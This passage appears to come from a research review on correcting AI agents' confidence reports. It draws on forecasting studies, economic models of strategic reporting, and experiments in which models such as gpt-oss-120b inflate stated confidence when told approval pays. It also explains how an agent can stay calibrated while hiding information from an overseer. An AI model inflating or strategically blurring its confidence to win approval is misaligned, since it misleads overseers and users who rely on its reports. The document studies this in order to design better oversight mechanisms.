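Untrained individuals had a Brier score of 0.19 in the comparison with superforecasters, who scored 0.08. The events in that comparison happened about 20% of the time, so someone who knew this rate and gave it as the forecast for every question would have scored about 0.16. The untrained individuals therefore did worse than a constant forecast, as the coding agents did in the earlier tests.

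A correction can remove bias because past outcomes show the bias's direction, but it can only reduce the error from noise. Noise makes forecasts too extreme, so moving them toward the base rate helps on average, although the correction can't identify which reports were noisy.

In the model, a forecaster with information g and noise d, corrected as well as possible, is equivalent to an unbiased, noise-free forecaster with information g²/(g + d), on a scale where 1 is perfect foresight. For untrained individuals, g was 0.32 and d was 1.02, which gives 0.08. For superforecasters, g was 0.60 and d was 0.28, which gives 0.41. Correction would therefore leave most of the gap between the two groups.

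Averaging, which leaves a shared bias in place, complements a discount because it works almost entirely by reducing noise.

### Weighting experts by their record

An overseer can choose which experts to listen to instead of correcting what they say. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which risk analysts use for subjects such as volcanic eruptions and nuclear safety, bases this choice on test questions. Experts estimate quantities in their own field, some of which the analyst already knows. For each quantity, they give a value they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a middle value, and a value they think it has a 5% chance of exceeding.

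If an expert is accurate, 5% of the true answers should fall below the lowest value, 45% in each of the two middle ranges, and 5% above the highest. The expert's accuracy score is the probability that an accurate expert would, by chance, miss these proportions by at least as much as this expert did. A second score is higher when the expert's ranges are narrower. The expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the accuracy score is below a cutoff.

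Critics ask whether the weights predict performance on new questions or just reward luck on the test. In *Comment on Cooke's Classical Method* (2008), Robert Clemen argued that the method had not shown a consistent advantage over equal weights out of sample. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, learned weights from 80% of the test questions in each of 33 studies and applied them to the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 26 studies on a combined measure of accuracy and narrowness. They did worse on accuracy alone, and the gain came from much narrower ranges.

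This evidence gives an overseer of agents reason to weight models with good records more heavily, but it doesn't show that weighting makes the stated probabilities more trustworthy. It also depends on the test questions resembling the real ones, much as a discount factor depends on past tasks resembling the next one.

### Forecasting systems that rescale their own probabilities

Developers of AI forecasting systems have borrowed these corrections. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which ten agents built on OpenAI's o3 model separately search the news and estimate the probability of an event. A supervising agent looks into their disagreements, and a final step rescales the result.

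Alur and colleagues found that language models hedge, so the rescaling makes the forecasts more extreme. A model may forecast 60% when the evidence supports 85%, or stop at 95% for something already certain because "unexpected things might happen". The researchers suspect that training on human feedback causes the hedging, and found that changing the prompt did little to prevent it.

They used a slope of √3, about 1.73, which comes from a theoretical paper and needed no fitting. It turns 60% into 67%, 70% into 81%, and 30% into 19%. On 498 questions from ForecastBench, a standard test of AI forecasting, they compared several corrections:

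| Correction | Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1140 |
| Fixed slope of √3 | 0.1076 |
| Platt scaling learned on the same benchmark | 0.1071 |
| Platt scaling learned on a different benchmark | 0.1104 |
| Isotonic regression learned on the same benchmark | 0.1097 |
| Isotonic regression learned on a different benchmark | 0.1134 |

The fixed slope improved the score by about 6%. This moved the system from slightly behind the superforecasters' median forecast, which scored 0.1110, to slightly ahead, although the final difference was not statistically significant. Learning the curve on other questions instead lost about half of the gain, and isotonic regression, which is more flexible, lost nearly all of it.

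Hedging may explain only part of the gain. The system combines ten forecasts, and an average tends to be too cautious even when the individual forecasts are not. Rescaling also improved the superforecasters' median, with a best slope of 1.72. The AI system's best slope was higher, at 2.27, which is consistent with some extra hedging by the model.

Whatever the cause, a blanket downward discount would have made these forecasts worse. Multiplying a hedged forecast of 60% by 0.48, the discount factor for GPT-5.2-Codex's finished patches, would give 29%. If the event's true chance were 85%, the expected Brier score would be 0.32 worse than the best possible, compared with 0.06 worse for the raw forecast and 0.03 worse for the rescaled one. Language models can be too confident about their own code and too cautious about world events, so an overseer needs to find out which way the model errs on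 each kind of question.

Sharpening improves forecasts that are on the right side of 50% and worsens the others, so it would make an overconfident agent's reports of failed work even more misleading. Alur and colleagues regard better evidence as the main way to improve a forecast. On 64 questions that were still open when their system made its forecasts, its Brier score was 0.10 with news search and 0.36 without it.

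OpenAI's o3 is now several generations old, and newer models may hedge less. Later work on such corrections includes a calibrator for model forecasts in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026).

### How forecasting differs from overseeing agents

Tournament questions are written so that anyone can settle them from public events. The person learning the correction therefore eventually gets an outcome for every forecast with almost no effort, and one outcome scores everyone who answered the question. By contrast, an overseer of coding agents usually has to put effort into each check, and each check covers only one agent's work on one task. The overseer may also check mainly the work that looks doubtful, which would distort the record.

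Forecasters in these studies also had little to gain from simply stating a high probability. The Good Judgment Project taught them how the Brier score worked and used it to score their forecasts, and nobody accepted or rejected their work based on how confident they said they were.

Competition may have affected the reports. In the last ten days or so before questions closed, superforecasters became more biased than ordinary teams, with too many forecasts near zero. Satopää and colleagues suspect that this happened because superforecasters wanted to finish first. Someone who believes that an event has a 5% chance but reports 0.5% gets a slightly better score 95% of the time and a worse one otherwise. The expected Brier score worsens from 0.0475 to 0.0495, but a lucky run could win the tournament. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) adds that some platforms use improper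 scoring rules, which reward forecasts that differ from what the forecaster believes.

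## Theory of reporting to an overseer who applies a known correction

Recalibration assumes that reports keep their old meaning. If a model overstates out of habit, it will do so however the overseer uses its reports, and past outcomes are a good guide to interpreting the next one. But a model may instead choose its reports for the effect they will have. If it learns that the overseer discounts them, it has a reason to change them.

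Since the early 1980s, economists have studied reports meant to sway the reader, mostly reports by people, such as stock analysts whose employers profit when clients buy. In most of their models, the reader knows the reporter's motive and corrects for it. How much the reader can still learn depends mainly on how much the reporter loses by exaggerating and on whether the reporting scale has an upper limit.

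### When exaggeration is free

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyzed what economists call cheap talk, in which a reporter can say anything without penalty and wants the reader to act as if the truth were somewhat higher than it is. They proved that such a reporter can convey only which of several ranges the truth lies in. The reporter cannot convey an exact value because a reader who believed exact claims, or who subtracted a fixed amount from them, would give the reporter a reason to claim more. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, repaired the proof and left the theorem intact.

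*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) works through the standard example, which is easy to restate in probabilities. Suppose an agent is equally likely to hold any belief from 0 to 100%, and it always wants the overseer's belief to be 10 points higher than its own. At most two messages can have distinct meanings, "below 30%" and "above 30%", which the overseer reads as 15% and 65%. An agent at exactly 30% would like the overseer to believe 40%. Both readings are 25 points away from that, so it has no preference between the messages. If the agent wants only 5 extra points, three messages can have distinct meanings. If it wants 25 or more, its messages carry no information.

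Many overseers are in that last position. An agent that only wants its work accepted would like the overseer to be 100% confident in the work every time. If the agent faces no penalty for what it reports, an overseer who understands the agent's incentive will ignore its reports, and no discount factor can recover what the agent believes.

### When exaggeration has a price

Exaggerating usually has a downside for the reporter. Kartik mentions random audits with penalties, the effort of falsifying records, and people's aversion to lying. For an AI agent, the downside could come from training or from a score on audited reports. Under the Brier score, for example, an agent that believes the probability is p but reports m expects a score that is worse by (m − p)² than if it had reported p.

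Suppose the agent gains a for each unit of belief it creates in the overseer, and pays k(m − p)² for exaggerating. If the overseer takes the report at face value, the agent chooses m to maximize

a × m − k(m − p)²

The gain from a slightly higher report is a, and the extra cost is 2k(m − p). These balance at

m = p + a/(2k)

With a at 1 and k at 5, every report is 10 points too high, whatever the agent believes.

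Suppose the overseer works this out and subtracts 10 points. The agent's gain becomes a × (m − 0.1), which is lower than before by a constant. A constant doesn't affect which report is best, so the agent still adds 10 points, and the overseer can subtract them to learn exactly what the agent believes.

Each exaggeration lowers the agent's payoff by 0.05 and deceives nobody, but the agent would do worse if it stopped. If it believes 60% and reports 60%, the overseer infers 50%, so the agent saves 0.05 but loses 0.1. Under a known correction of this kind, the overseer underestimates an agent that tells the truth.

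Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, proved that this kind of decoding can work under broad conditions if the scale has no upper limit. The amount to subtract may vary with the report. On a scale that starts at zero, a reporter whose true value is zero has no reason to inflate, because the reader already takes the lowest report to mean the lowest true value. In their example with quadratic costs, inflation starts at zero and rises with the true value toward the same fixed amount, a/(2k).

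They also studied an audience in which some readers infer the truth from the report and others take it literally. Suppose lying carries no penalty, the reporter wants the average reader to believe 5 points more than the truth, and a fifth of the readers are credulous. The reporter then inflates by 25 points. The credulous readers overestimate by 25 points and the others are exactly right, so the average belief is 5 points too high. If only a tenth of the readers were credulous, the reporter would inflate by 50 points. This matters when an agent's report goes both to an overseer who corrects it and to a customer who doesn't, because the overseer's ability to correct the report doesn't help the customer.

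### What changes near 100%

Probabilities cannot exceed 100%, so an agent that adds 10 points to every report cannot add the full amount when it believes more than 90%. Agents that believe 92%, 96% and 100% all report 100%, and the overseer cannot tell them apart. This is called pooling. Subtracting 10 points from each report would give 90%, which is too low for all three.

Some agents below 90% also join the pool. An agent at 88% could report 98%, which the overseer would decode as 88%. If it reports 100% instead, the overseer treats it as a typical member of the pool, at about 92%. The agent gains more from this higher estimate than it loses by exaggerating more, so it reports 100%.

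Kartik proved that no level of lying cost prevents pooling at the top, although a higher cost makes the pool smaller. Applying his method to the example above, with beliefs ranging evenly from 0 to 100%, gives these results:

| Inflation away from the ends of the scale | Agents that report 100% | What the overseer should believe on seeing 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | those above 92% | 96% |
| 10 points | those above 84% | 92% |
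| 20 points | those above 68% | 84% |
| 30 points | those above 53% | 77% |

If a is at least twice k, every agent reports 100% and the overseer learns nothing.

With 10 points of inflation, agents just below the pool report about 94%, and no agent reports anything between 94% and 100%. A cluster of reports at 100% with a gap below it may therefore indicate pooling. This is weak evidence when the agents are language models, because they tend to report round numbers anyway, as Armstrong found in testing MARGIN.

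The overseer can still learn from a band table of outcomes that a report of 100% means 92% on average. Such a table would be calibrated, but it would give the same figure for an agent at 85% and an agent at 99%. These are the agents an overseer most needs to tell apart when deciding which finished jobs are safe to leave unchecked.

### Two faults of a public multiplier

Overseers are more likely to multiply a report by a discount factor than to subtract a calculated amount. If an overseer announces a factor of 0.67, the cap described earlier means that even an agent that is certain and correct gets a reading of only 67%. An agent that honestly reports 80% gets a reading of 54%. If the overseer accepts work only when the reading is above 60%, even an agent that would otherwise be honest needs to report at least 90% to have its work accepted.

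One honest report does little to raise the correction factor, because the overseer estimates it from many reports. If forty agents share a factor, each agent gets the full benefit of its own exaggeration, while the resulting fall in the factor affects all forty.

Re-estimating the correction factor creates a further problem. Suppose an agent knows that it has a 40% chance of success on half of its tasks and a 60% chance on the other half. It wants the overseer to believe that each chance is 1.5 times as high, so it divides the inflated figure by the current factor and reports the result, up to 100%. After each round, the overseer sets the new factor to the success rate divided by the mean report.

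| Round | Factor in use | Reports on the two kinds of task | What the overseer reads | New factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 60% and 90% | 60% and 90% | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 90% and 100% | 60% and 67% | 0.53 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 100% and 100% | 53% and 53% | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 100% and 100% | 50% and 50% | 0.50 |

The factor of 0.67 that the overseer calculated after round 1 would have corrected that round's reports exactly, to 40% and 60%. By round 3, the agent gives the same report for both kinds of task. The averages are correct from round 4 on, so the overseer's records look well calibrated, but the reports no longer contain any information.

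This spiral depends on what the agent wants. An agent with a fixed target, such as a number that will get its work accepted, has to exaggerate more when the factor falls. The agent in the lying-cost example instead gains in proportion to the overseer's belief, so a multiplier f reduces its gain from each extra point of exaggeration. Its inflation falls from a/(2k) to af/(2k), which is a drop from 10 points to 6.7 at a factor of 0.67. If that agent believes 50% on every task, repeatedly re-estimating the factor brings it to about 0.85, where it settles with 8.5 points of inflation. But a fixed target is a realistic motive, since overseers usually make yes-or-no decisions.

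### A score for accuracy and a prize for approval

In *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, Lovén and Tarkoma (2026) study an overseer who uses an agent's report to decide whether to approve its work, and who knows that agents will adapt to how that decision is made. A proper scoring rule rewards the agent for accuracy, and the agent also values approval for its own sake. The scoring rule alone would make honesty optimal, as Lovén (2026) shows for a family of such rules in *Honest Reporting in Scored Oversight*, but approval gives the agent a reason to exaggerate.

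Suppose the overseer loses 1 unit by checking a task and 2.5 units by accepting a failure. The overseer should then approve any task with more than a 60% chance of success and check the rest. Suppose also that the agent knows its true chance of success, p, that its reports are graded with the Brier score, and that approval is worth as much to the agent as 0.04 points of that score.

If the overseer approves every report of at least 60%, an agent whose true figure is 45% will report 60%, because exaggerating lowers its payoff by 0.15², or 0.0225, while approval raises it by 0.04. Every agent above 40% gets approval, including many whose work the overseer should have checked.

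Lovén and Tarkoma's solution is to raise the bar until an agent exactly at the break-even point is indifferent between honesty and exaggeration. Under the Brier score, the bar is

break-even chance + √(prize) = 0.6 + √0.04 = 0.8

| Agent's true chance | Cost of reporting 80% | Report | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.090 | 50% | check |
| 59% | 0.044 | 59% | check |
| 61% | 0.036 | 80% | approve |
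| 75% | 0.003 | 80% | approve |
| 90% | no need to move | 90% | approve |

Agents below 60% would lose more than 0.04 by exaggerating enough to reach the bar, so they report honestly and the overseer checks their work. Agents between 60% and 80% all report 80%, but the overseer still approves exactly the right tasks despite this exaggeration.

This bar is right both for an agent that usually succeeds and for one that usually fails, as long as the break-even chance, the score and the prize stay the same. A discount factor, by contrast, depends on how many good and bad tasks there are.

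The reported number becomes unreliable. Suppose the overseer approves 100 tasks with true chances of success spread evenly between 60% and 80%. All the reports are 80%, so someone who uses them to plan repairs will expect 20 failures, but about 30 tasks will fail. Lovén and Tarkoma warn of the same problem wherever someone else uses the number, such as when a doctor reads a triage score or an insurer sets a premium. Averaging several agents' reports does not remove this shared bias.

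An overseer should also avoid correcting twice. A band table built from past outcomes would map a reported 80% to about 70%. If the overseer then compared the corrected 70% with the raised bar of 80%, none of the tasks reported at 80% would pass, although all of them should.

### Why the overseer cannot keep both the number and the decision

Some approval rules let the overseer recover what the agent believes. Suppose the overseer approves each task with probability equal to the reported confidence, so a report of 70% has a 70% chance of approval. Each extra point of reported confidence is then worth the same to the agent, as in the lying-cost example, with a = 0.04 and k = 1. Every agent whose belief is away from the ends of the scale inflates its report by 2 points, which the overseer can subtract.

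But this rule makes poor decisions likely. An agent with a 30% chance of success gets approval about a third of the time, and an agent with a 90% chance sometimes has its work checked needlessly. If true chances of success range evenly from 0 to 100%, a perfect rule would save the overseer 0.2 units per task compared with checking everything. Approving in proportion to the report loses about 60% of that saving.

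Lovén and Tarkoma prove that the conflict is general. Any approval rule that sorts the agents perfectly makes some of them exaggerate, and all those between the break-even chance and the bar give the same report. A charge on approval equal to the prize would restore honesty, but they note that an AI agent has no budget to pay it.

The rule can also move from refusal to approval gradually. In the example, the overseer could let the probability of approval rise from zero at a report of 60% to certainty at 80%, following the curve (r − 0.6)²/0.04, where r is the report. A report of 70% would then win approval a quarter of the time. Agents above 60% would still all raise their reports to at least 80%, and agents below 60% would still leave theirs unchanged. A rule can sort perfectly only if it rises steeply enough somewhere, which in this example means by at least 10 percentage points of approval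 probability per percentage point of reported confidence.

### When no bar exists

The bar can't go above 100%. An agent at the break-even chance of 60% loses at most (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16, by exaggerating as much as possible. If approval is worth more than that, agents below 60% will report 100% to get it, and no bar separates them from better agents. In general, under the Brier score, a bar exists only if

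prize ≤ (1 − break-even chance)²

The limit shrinks quickly as failures become more serious. It is 0.0625 when the break-even chance is 75% and 0.01 when it is 90%. A bar is therefore least likely to exist for work where an overseer most wants to avoid accepting a failure.

As a partial remedy, Lovén and Tarkoma propose approving reports of 100% only some of the time. If the prize is 0.25 and the break-even chance is 60%, approving 64% of those reports reduces the expected prize to 0.16. Agents whose chance is below 60% then stop exaggerating, but the overseer has to check 36% of the tasks that deserved approval.

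Another option is the logarithmic score, which penalizes an agent by the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. An agent that reports 100% and fails receives an infinite penalty, so some bar below 100% always exists in theory. But no real training process can impose an infinite penalty, and any cap on the penalty brings back a limit on the prize.

### Passing a calibration test while withholding information

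An overseer might avoid these calculations by trusting any agent whose past reports were calibrated. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) shows how much a strategic forecaster can still influence such an overseer. In the paper's model, the reader compares each stated probability with how often the event happened. If the two agree closely enough, the reader believes the next forecast; otherwise, the forecaster is heavily penalized.

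In their example, tomorrow's weather is the same as today's with probability 80%. An honest forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain after a rainy day and 20% after a dry one. A second forecaster, who knows just as much, mixes the two kinds of day and says only 60% or 40%. If two-thirds of the days labeled 60% follow rain and one-third follow dry weather, it rains on 60% of them in the long run. Both forecasters pass the test, but a third who says 100% and 0% fails.

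Jain and Perchet prove that this pattern holds in general for processes whose statistical behavior is stable over time. A forecaster who passes the test can merge honest forecasts into less informative ones with the right average, but can't make them more extreme than the truth. The first and second forecasters both have an expected calibration error of zero, but the honest one has an AUROC of 0.80 and the other has 0.60.

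An agent can use this freedom to get more of its work accepted. Suppose it has an 80% chance of success on each of 50 tasks and a 20% chance on each of another 50, and the overseer approves any task with a reported chance of at least 60%, with the same costs as before. An honest agent gets approval for the first 50 tasks, of which about 10 fail. Those failures cost 25 units and checking the other 50 tasks costs 50, for a total of 75.

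A strategic agent reports 60% on all 50 good tasks and 25 of the bad ones, and 20% on the other 25. Of the 75 tasks labeled 60%, 45 should succeed (40 good and 5 bad), which is exactly 60%. The overseer approves all 75 and loses 75 units to the 30 failures and 25 to checks, for a total of 100, the same as if it had checked every task. The reports are perfectly calibrated, but the agent's strategy has removed all the benefit the overseer would have got from honest reports.

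No recalibration map can detect or repair this, since the stated probabilities already match the outcomes. The Brier score does rise, from 0.16 to 0.22, so an overseer should track discrimination or a proper score as well as calibration. But a low AUROC doesn't prove that the agent is withholding anything, because the agent may not know which tasks are hard.

Jain and Perchet cite a 1998 result by Foster and Vohra that a forecaster who knows nothing about a process can still produce calibrated forecasts for it, so a good calibration record isn't evidence of knowledge.

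The forecaster may be vague for reasons other than approval. In another of Jain and Perchet's examples, a financial platform knows that the chance of a good market is either 5% or 95%. It profits from the time users spend looking for more information and from a reputation for precision. Its best forecasts are 15% and 85%, which are calibrated but less useful than the true probabilities.

An overseer who learns gradually from outcomes can do worse still. Jain and Perchet construct a case in which the forecaster uses two labels honestly for half of the game and then swaps their meanings. After each label, the reader chooses the action that has done best with that label so far, so it keeps following the old meanings until many bad outcomes outweigh the earlier good ones. The forecaster's average payoff rises from 2 to about 2.5. A reader who gives more weight to recent outcomes, as MARGIN does,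 should notice the swap sooner.

### How well the assumptions fit AI agents

The overseer in Lovén and Tarkoma's model knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. For a deployed model, that ratio, the prize, comes from training the overseer may never have seen. Small errors in estimating it do little harm. With a bar at 80%, agents win approval if their chance of success is above 0.8 − √(prize), so an overseer who assumes a prize of 0.04 expects a cutoff of 60%. If the prize is actually 0.09, the cutoff is 50%, and if it is 0.01, the cutoff is 70%. When true chances range evenly from 0 to 100%, the overseer loses only about 6% of the possible saving in either case, because the misjudged tasks are close to break-even. But at a prize of 0.36, even agents with a 20% chance get approval, and the overseer does no better than by checking everything.

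More basically, an agent may face no penalty for exaggerating. If nobody scores its confidence against outcomes, in training or afterward, the gain from exaggerating is effectively unlimited relative to the penalty. Its reports are then close to cheap talk, unless it has some other reason to be honest, such as training against deception.

The models also assume that reporters maximize their own payoff. If agents instead report honestly, a bar at 80% makes the overseer needlessly check every task between 60% and 80%, which loses a quarter of the possible saving in the example. Setting the bar at 60% for agents that exaggerate optimally loses the same amount. An overseer who doesn't know which kind of agent it has therefore can't treat the higher bar as the safe choice.

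Maximizing takes more than a general tendency to exaggerate. With a sharp bar at 80%, an agent at 65% gains nothing by reporting 66% or 70%, so a model whose reports shift gradually during training might never learn to report 80%. Under the curved rule described above, each small increase helps an agent above 60% and hurts one below it, so gradual learning should lead to the predicted reports.

An AI model also has to learn about the correction before it can adjust its reports. It may read about the correction in its instructions, or training may reward reports that do well under it. Otherwise, a model with fixed weights and no memory between tasks will keep reporting as before, even if the correction is public knowledge. The overseer can treat this way of reporting as a habit, even if it started as a successful strategy in training, until the model changes or learns of the correction.

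Lovén and Tarkoma also make the simplifying assumption that the agent knows its true chance of success. The coding agents in the earlier tests didn't, since their estimates barely separated good patches from bad ones. An agent that sincerely believes its chance is 85% when it is actually 35% clears an 80% bar without exaggerating. Raising the bar to offset strategic exaggeration doesn't correct a mistaken belief, so an overseer may need both a recalibration map for the mistake and a higher bar for the exaggeration.

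The overseer can't tell from outcomes alone how much of each correction to apply. If reports of 80% come true 60% of the time, the 20-point gap could come from error, inflation or both. The number of outcomes needed to detect a gap grows with the inverse square of its size, so a 5-point gap takes about 16 times as many as a 20-point gap. To separate the causes, the overseer can vary what the agent stands to gain while keeping the tasks the same. A strategic agent should report higher numbers when approval is worth more, while an agent that overestimates out of habit should report the same numbers.

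## Experiments in which language models gain from a higher report

The theory of strategic reporting assumes an agent that understands its incentives and acts on them. Two experiments published in October 2026 tested language models by telling them what they would gain from a higher report. The models inflated their reports, though often by less than would have maximized their gain.

### A fee for getting the task

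*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a user who faces two tasks, one after the other. Each finished task is worth 1 to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort worth 0.50, or pay an agent 0.10 to try. Hiring the agent is therefore better than doing the task herself only if its chance of success is above 60%.

Each task is either easy for the agent, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance. The agent knows which it is and reports one of those two numbers. The user doesn't know whether the agent is honest, or whether it is able (80% of its tasks are easy) or weak (20% are). She learns about both from its report and, if she hires it, from the result. The agent collects its fee whether or not it succeeds.

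If the user believed every report, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, since even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent could then report 85% on a hard task, collect the fee and keep its reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is therefore never an equilibrium of the game. How much the agent should exaggerate depends on what it could lose in the second round. If it would keep its reputation after a failure and the user hires only after high reports, it should report 85% on every hard task.

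The researchers had gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, play the agent. They told it in the prompt that it would earn 0.10 in each round if the user hired it and nothing otherwise, and that it should maximize its weighted total over the two rounds. They also wrote "You are STRATEGIC and HIGH-ABILITY" and explained that a strategic agent's report need not match the truth. The model was given its true chance of success, so a false report could not come from misjudging the task.

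The model gave 3,999 valid answers across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weights on the two rounds. It reported an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks. It reported the same chance on 98% of the easy tasks, so it very rarely understated its chances.

In 16 of the combinations where the theory predicts exaggeration on every hard task, the model exaggerated on 72% of the hard tasks. It seems to have held back because it underestimated the user's willingness to hire it, not because it was honest. When the payoffs it said it expected from the two reports differed, it chose the report with the higher payoff 95% of the time. But in cases where the user was certain to hire it after a high report, it put the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted her better would probably exaggerate more.

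The rate of exaggeration on hard tasks also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions. The headline figure comes from the version with the lowest rate. All five versions included both the payment and the instruction to play a strategist, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

### The same payoff with real questions

In a second test, the model answered multiple-choice mathematics questions once without the game and once in it, and each time stated its confidence in its answer on a continuous scale. The 1,088 pairs of answers covered 478 different questions.

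| | Outside the game | In the game |
|---|---|---|
| Mean stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Gap between confidence and accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Difference in mean confidence between right and wrong answers | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy when stated confidence was 90% or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but only about a third of the increase came from higher confidence. The rest came from a drop in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The loss of discrimination is stronger evidence of strategic reporting, and it doesn't depend on why accuracy fell. In the game, 56% of the reports were exactly 100%, which resembles the pooling the theory predicts.

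A discount factor learned without the payoff would have corrected the reports in the game too little. Outside the game, reports of 90% or more averaged 98% and were right 87% of the time, which gives a factor of 0.88. Reports in the same range also averaged 98% in the game, so the factor would have lowered them to about 86%, still 12 points above their accuracy.

### How much of the damage a correction can repair

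Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the measured exaggeration would reduce the user's payoff. With an honest agent, the user gains more than she would by doing every task herself. A user who takes the exaggerated reports at face value would lose 68% of that additional gain.

They then considered a user who, like an overseer with a perfect recalibration map, knows exactly how often the agent exaggerates and responds as well as possible. She still suffers 71% of the loss, because the reports no longer contain the information she needs. Correction therefore raises the share of the gain she keeps from 32% to about 52%.

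A simplified version with one round and 100 tasks shows where the loss comes from. On average, hiring the agent instead of doing the task herself gains the user 0.25 if the task is easy and loses her 0.45 if it is hard. Suppose she knows whether the agent is able or weak, and knows that both kinds exaggerate at the measured rate.

| User's total gain from having the agent | Honest reports | Exaggerated, taken at face value | Exaggerated, perfectly corrected |
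|---|---|---|---|
| Able agent (80 easy tasks) | 20.0 | 14.6 | 14.6 |
| Weak agent (20 easy tasks) | 5.0 | −15.2 | 0 |

When the able agent gives a high report, it has a 76% chance of success. This is still above 60%, so the corrected user hires it for the same 11 hard tasks as the trusting user and gains nothing from the correction. When the weak agent gives a high report, it has only a 36% chance of success, so the corrected user never hires it. She avoids a large loss but also gives up its help on the easy tasks.

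The 68% and 71% depend on the fee, the effort and the chances of success in this game. They also depend on the assumption that strategic agents always report 85% in the second round, since the researchers measured only the first. For most of the calculation, the researchers also assumed that weak agents exaggerate as often as able ones. In a smaller test, however, the share of hard tasks on which the model exaggerated was 11 percentage points lower when it was told it was weak.

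Knowing the reporting rule can hurt a user who is wrong about the agents she faces. When all the agents were strategic and more than 73% of them were able, the user who knew the rule did worse on average than the trusting user, because she underestimated how many agents were able and refused too much good work.

### Competing for a limited number of places

An overseer with many agents may use only the few results reported with the highest confidence. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, using 200 web-search queries and six agents, two built on each of Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The system selected two agents for each query.

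The researchers held each agent's search result, evidence and initial confidence constant. They then asked the same model for a final confidence under three sets of terms.

| Terms given to the agent | Mean confidence, compared with no payoff | Agents below the cutoff that crossed it |
|---|---|---|
| No payoff | — | 0% |
| Reward for selection | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Reward for selection, plus a Brier score for accuracy | +0.070 | 51.6% |

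The no-payoff version controls for the effect of asking again, so the result is better evidence than the Confidence Game that the payoff itself changes reports.

The accuracy score reduced inflation but didn't stop it, because a prize can outweigh the Brier penalty, as approval did in the earlier example. Suppose selection is worth b, the Brier score has weight w, and the agent has to overstate by d to be selected. The overstatement costs it w × d², so overstating pays whenever

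b > w × d², or d < √(b/w)

Quadrupling the weight on the accuracy score only halves the largest overstatement that leaves the agent better off. No finite weight reduces it to zero, because the agent gets the whole benefit as soon as its report crosses the cutoff, while the penalty for a very small overstatement is close to zero. The overseer also can't raise the cutoff as described earlier, because the other agents' reports set it.

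Zhou and colleagues set both b and w to 1 in the web-search tests, so agents could gain by crossing the cutoff from any distance, but some stayed below it. When the researchers gave agents a tool that listed the expected payoff of each possible report, the share that crossed rose to 75.3%. Agents that are better at calculating may therefore exaggerate more under this kind of scoring.

### Making honesty the best-paying report

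The simplest remedy is to subtract b from the score of every agent the system selects, so that only the accuracy score affects which report is best for the agent. This is a version of the charge on approval mentioned earlier. Zhou and colleagues call it Compensated Proper Scoring and credit it to a 2011 paper by Craig Boutilier.

Random audits let the system score accuracy without checking every agent. The system sets the chance of an audit before it sees the reports, and it audits some agents it selected and some it did not. It divides each audited agent's score by the chance of an audit. If that chance is 30%, an audited score is multiplied by about 3.3 and an unaudited agent scores zero, so the expected score is the same as if the system had checked everyone. Auditing unselected agents also avoids a problem in the Confidence Game, where the user never finds out how the agent would have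 done on the tasks she kept.

But with fewer audits, payments depend more on luck. With a 10% chance of an audit, payments varied far more than with full checking (15 times the variance in the web-search test), and the system audited nobody on more than half of the queries.

The second mechanism, Audited Pivot Scoring, keeps the compensation, the audits and the accuracy score, and adds a charge for displacing other agents. A selected agent earns credit if its work proves good and is charged for the value the other agents lose because it took the place. Suppose there is one place, and an agent that believes it has a 40% chance of doing good work has a rival that reports 60%. If the agent takes the place by reporting 61%, it can expect a credit of 0.40 and a charge of 0.60, a net loss of 0.20. The accuracy score deducts another 0.044, which is all the agent would lose under compensation alone.

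The charge matters most near the cutoff. If the agent instead believes 59%, crossing the cutoff lowers its accuracy score by only about 0.0001 but adds a displacement charge of 0.01. The charge alone would not produce honest numbers, because it is the same for every report that leads to the same selection. In one example, an agent that believed 16.5% could have reported anything from 1% to 36% without changing its charge. The accuracy score makes 16.5% the single best report.

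Zhou and colleagues compared the mechanisms using the models with the payoff tool, which did not mark the best report or submit one:

| | Accuracy score only | Compensated Proper Scoring | Audited Pivot Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean distance from initial confidence | 0.325 | 0.007 | 0.014 |
| Agents below the cutoff that crossed it | 75.3% | 2.1% | 0.8% |
| Queries with the selection that initial confidence implied | 0% | 92.5% | 85.5% |
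| Brier score | 0.729 | 0.412 | 0.403 |

Both mechanisms removed nearly all the inflation, and the simpler one, compensation alone, led to the right selection more often. Adding the displacement charge helped when payoff calculations were unreliable. In simulations where a program chose reports using noisy payoff estimates, the selection matched the one implied by initial confidence on 59.7% of queries with the charge and 41.0% without it.

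Both mechanisms also require the system to know how much the agent values being selected. When the system misjudged this value by 5% in the simulations, the share of correct selections fell from 100% to 46.5% with the charge and to about 15% without it. The mechanisms therefore suit rewards that the system itself gives out, but they are not guaranteed to work against a preference for approval that a model acquired in training.

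Restoring honesty did not make the reports accurate. The Brier score of about 0.41 under both mechanisms is far worse than the 0.25 an agent would get by always reporting 50%. The agents reported what they believed, but their beliefs were inaccurate, so an overseer would still need a recalibration map.

When the agents revised their confidence together before reporting, their beliefs became better calibrated, with the Brier score (lower is better) improving from 0.414 to 0.198. But the quality of the selected search results fell from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale where 1 is best.

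### Inflation without a stated payoff

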